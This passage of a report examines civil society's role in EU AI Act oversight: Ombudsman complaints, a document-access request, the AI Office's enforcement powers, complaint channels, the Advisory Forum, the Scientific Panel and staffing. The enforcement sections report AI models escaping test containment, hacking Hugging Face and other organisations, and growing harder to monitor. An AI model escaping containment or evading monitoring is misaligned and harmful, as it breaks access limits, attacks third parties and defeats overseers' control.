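- Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

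Such ties do not prove a conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He asked whether the three had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks, because it can affect which objections reach the drafters, but there is no evidence that the consultants slanted anything. Wavestone would not say what it did, and the watchdogs said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

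The Ombudsman has had some success with this kind of complaint before. After one of her office's earlier inquiries, EU law was changed to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. This case has no known outcome, and the Ombudsman may never have opened an inquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries* shows no conflict-of-interest cases about the consultants between 11 July 2025 and early November 2026. The three ongoing AI inquiries that Anjinho named, listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* in May 2026, do not include one about them either.

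In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory made a second complaint, this time about CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that are writing technical standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The standards cover high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. The group objected that the committee responsible did not publish its members' names, their interests or its minutes, and that large technology companies dominated it. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for how the standards bodies worked. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said that the Commission's position was hard to reconcile with recent case law, which treats such standards as part of EU law and requires the Commission to monitor their development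 in detail.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work but said it could not interfere in the technical drafting. The complaint was against the Commission as a whole, but the AI Office is involved because it supplies five of the seven Commission officials who follow the committee as non-voting observers. By April 2026 Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission had explained its efforts to include civil society. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, however, she still wanted to know whether the Commission could force the standards bodies to be more open.

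The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency. This gave some support to the main demand of the watchdog that had brought the complaint.

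The third complaint concerned the wider Commission rather than the Code. In 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the supervisory board of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby wrote to the Commission in June to object. Snabe also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). He had suspended his advisory roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but the groups thought these roles could still influence him (Transparency International EU, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

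The inquiry that Anjinho opened in September 2026 was narrower than the groups' objections. She asked the Commission to answer their letter, which it had left unanswered for three months, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). A further case, dated 12 November, concerns whether the appointment itself complied with the EU's staff rules and the Commission's rules on special advisers. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) gives no outcome.

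Another AI inquiry in 2026 did concern the Code, but it came from a Member of the European Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, rather than from civil society. He argued that the Code unlawfully exempts providers from reporting energy use when they lack the data (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 2025). The Commission had answered that it could only judge the Code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

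### The request for the drafting documents

In December 2025, a researcher studying civil society's role in the drafting asked the AI Office for lists of participants, meeting records, written comments and papers describing the consultants' tasks. EU law gives the Commission 15 working days to answer such requests, which it can extend once. The Commission missed the extended deadline and replied on 10 February 2026, proposing that the researcher choose 15 documents. He objected that this limit had no basis in law and would leave him too little to study.

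The exchange still showed that the Commission has a list of participating organisations and a list of all participants, so the information Pfister Fetz had asked for exists. The Commission also has five sets of workshop minutes, though it says 40 workshops took place, and about eight documents that include a contract and progress reports on the drafting.

The Commission's total of 1,600 responses probably counts several forms from the same participants, and interest may have fallen from draft to draft. The Commission holds 354 forms on the first draft, 229 general forms on the second and 158 on the third. It also holds separate forms for individual working groups, and those for Working Group 2 fell from 150 on the second draft to 107 on the third.

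After the researcher narrowed his request, the Commission sent three more replies with 17 attachments in all. The covering messages do not list the attachments' contents, so it is not clear whether the Commission released the participant lists or any minutes of the provider workshops.

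## Civil society's part in enforcing the rules

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Civil society groups have no general right to bring a case against a model provider or to take part in one. They can advise the Office through the Act's Advisory Forum, and people with a background in AI safety organisations lead the Act's Scientific Panel. However, neither body can make the Office investigate or fine anyone.

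### The first months of enforcement

Until August the Office depended on providers' cooperation. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that providers would then have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), interview company staff during investigations. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine.

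The powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

On 24 August the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. He had found the Office very cooperative before the requests. He took them to mean that it now expected companies to have drafted their documentation and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

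The Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

So far, the Office's only publicly known steps against model providers are requests for information. Punishing anyone for the Hugging Face attack could be difficult, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement.

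### Who can complain

The Office has three channels for reporting suspected breaches. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. Those go through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open only to companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The third, the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, is for insiders.

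| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office alone supervises | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies building on another company's model | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to providers | Breaches involving models, or AI systems under the Office's supervision | Yes |

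A rights group therefore cannot file a formal complaint that a provider ignored discrimination when assessing its model's risks, although rights groups fought hard to get that assessment into the Code. It may be able to complain about a product. The complaints tool appears to cover ChatGPT, for instance, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models. But the group could not use the tool to argue that OpenAI had failed to assess the underlying model.

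A non-profit that had built its own AI system on another company's model might qualify as a downstream provider, though it would have to explain why it qualifies. Downstream providers have the right to complain about a model provider, but they are also its customers and have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, so complaining carries a commercial risk for most of them. They must give their names, the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the company they accuse can see the file when it defends itself. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, this is likely to affect how often companies use the complaint channel.

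Civil society groups can still send the Office evidence informally. Article 89 allows the Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers and does not prevent it from acting on an outside researcher's report. However, the article gives the researcher no right to a decision.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Office's power over AI systems, as distinct from models, comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2025 and the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Omnibus gave the Commission exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. It also gave the Commission powers to inspect companies,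 accept binding commitments from them and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover.

Rights and consumer groups objected to the Commission's process for changing the law. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, sent shortly before the final negotiations, they called the Omnibus "procedurally deeply flawed" and said it went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised. EDRi and AlgorithmWatch joined another letter in April 2026, arguing that the Advisory Forum could have advised on changes to the Act if it had existed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attacked the wider package of digital amendments as a product of lobbying by large technology companies.

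These objections concern how the EU changed its rules, not whether the Office should supervise such systems. Central supervision lets the groups take a complaint about an AI system on a large platform to one authority instead of up to 27 national ones. But the complaint then depends on an Office whose staff must also supervise the most powerful models.

### The Advisory Forum

The Forum is meant to give people outside government a regular way to advise the Commission and the AI Board. The Commission chooses the Forum's members, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission describes the membership as a "balanced selection of stakeholders" that includes industry, start-ups, academia, think tanks and civil society.

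Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had still not announced the members or a first meeting. Thirty organisations and five researchers then wrote to Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, to complain. According to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they had asked the Office several times how and when it would finish the selection and had not received enough information. The signatories included EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19 and BEUC, but not the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society or SaferAI.

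The letter's best argument was that access was unequal. Without the Forum, discussions about the Act took place mainly between the Office and the AI Board, and influencing them required contacts and experience in Brussels. This shut out many of the organisations that represent the people most affected by AI. The signatories also needed predictable dates because their funding was uncertain and they had to plan staff time. Small organisations had faced much the same problem during the drafting of the Code.

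The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, too late to advise on the Omnibus, the largest change to the Act since its adoption. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal on it six weeks earlier.

At its second meeting, on 16 November, the AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, one of the Office's more persistent critics, represents the non-commercial members. She co-wrote *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, which criticised the narrowing of the Code's risk list. Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of the Portuguese data analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial members. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names no other civil society group as a member.

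A co-chair can speak for the Forum but has little influence over the Office. Under the Act, the Forum prepares opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which the Commission does not have to follow. The November agenda reflected this advisory role. The Office briefed members on its enforcement work and presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. They also discussed the Forum's future work, which gave them a chance to propose their own topics. The Forum's main value to civil society is probably regular information about what the Office is doing, which was hard to get during the drafting.

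### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel has a more direct role in enforcement. The Commission appointed its experts in June 2026. They advise the Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to systemic risks. An alert gives the Office grounds to examine a model but does not oblige it to act.

After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel supplied questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission does not say which questions came from the panel. Even so, the Forum is not known to have contributed as directly to any enforcement step.

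Both of the panel's leaders have ties to the AI safety field, so safety organisations' way of thinking about risk is well represented in its leadership. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has been executive director of The Future Society. Members serve in a personal capacity, so The Future Society has no seat on the panel and cannot instruct Moës.

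The panel's first subjects are evaluations; cyber risk; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". They cover all four risks the Code specifies as systemic. Socio-technical risks could include discrimination, so rights groups have some reason to take their evidence to the panel as well as the Forum.

### What the groups now ask for

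In November 2026 safety organisations made two sets of requests, one about the details of procedure and the other about political will.

The Future of Life Institute made the procedural requests in response to a draft regulation on how the Commission should conduct cases about AI systems. The draft, published in October, covers a company's access to the evidence against it, the protection of its business secrets and the time the Commission has to impose a fine. The basic limit is five years, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

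The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the rules on access to the file and on limitation periods. It asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. The first request matters most to civil society because a researcher who reports a fault in a company's product may need that company's permission to keep studying it, and could lose access if the company learns who complained.

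The draft covers only the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under the Commission's supervision, so better protection would not give outsiders a say in cases about models. The Commission had already published a separate draft in March on how it would investigate and fine model providers.

The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety organisation CeSIA wrote an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the Member States. The letter addressed whether the EU would use its powers at all. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the three organisations. According to Uuk, they argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically in 2026, citing the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and attacks on European IT systems by AI systems that had escaped control.

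The signatories wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the full range of measures, from evaluating models to fining providers and taking models off the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about things like computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

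Verification is the more useful of the two demands on enforcement. The Code leaves several judgements to providers, including whether a model can skip external assessment. A regulator that cannot test those judgements has little basis for a fine, however willing it is to impose one. But verification takes skilled staff, and critics doubt that the Office has enough.

### Staff and pace

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Office's powers took effect. The Commission's figure for its AI safety unit is slightly higher, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

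In an open letter, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase staffing to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. They presumably meant the enforcement team, since the whole Office is already close to that size. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

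The Office has also had problems with money and recruitment. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the British institute that year.

The Commission responds that the team is growing and has the right skills. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping. When enforcement began, the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans to add 53, though some would manage a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing AI systems. It is unclear whether the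 two figures overlap.

A staff of 36 is less alarming if it supervises only the most powerful models. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that 5 to 15 companies are above the training threshold, which would mean between two and seven staff per company. But those companies have far larger technical teams, and the Omnibus has given the Office many more products to supervise.

Voss also criticised the Office's pace after the Hugging Face attack, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a fast-moving technology. Virkkunen replied to broader doubts about regulation by promising that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The Office did send its first requests for information within three weeks of gaining its powers, and providers of older models still have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models have no such grace period,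 so the law's timetable makes it harder to explain why the Office is not known to have gone beyond requests for information in their case.
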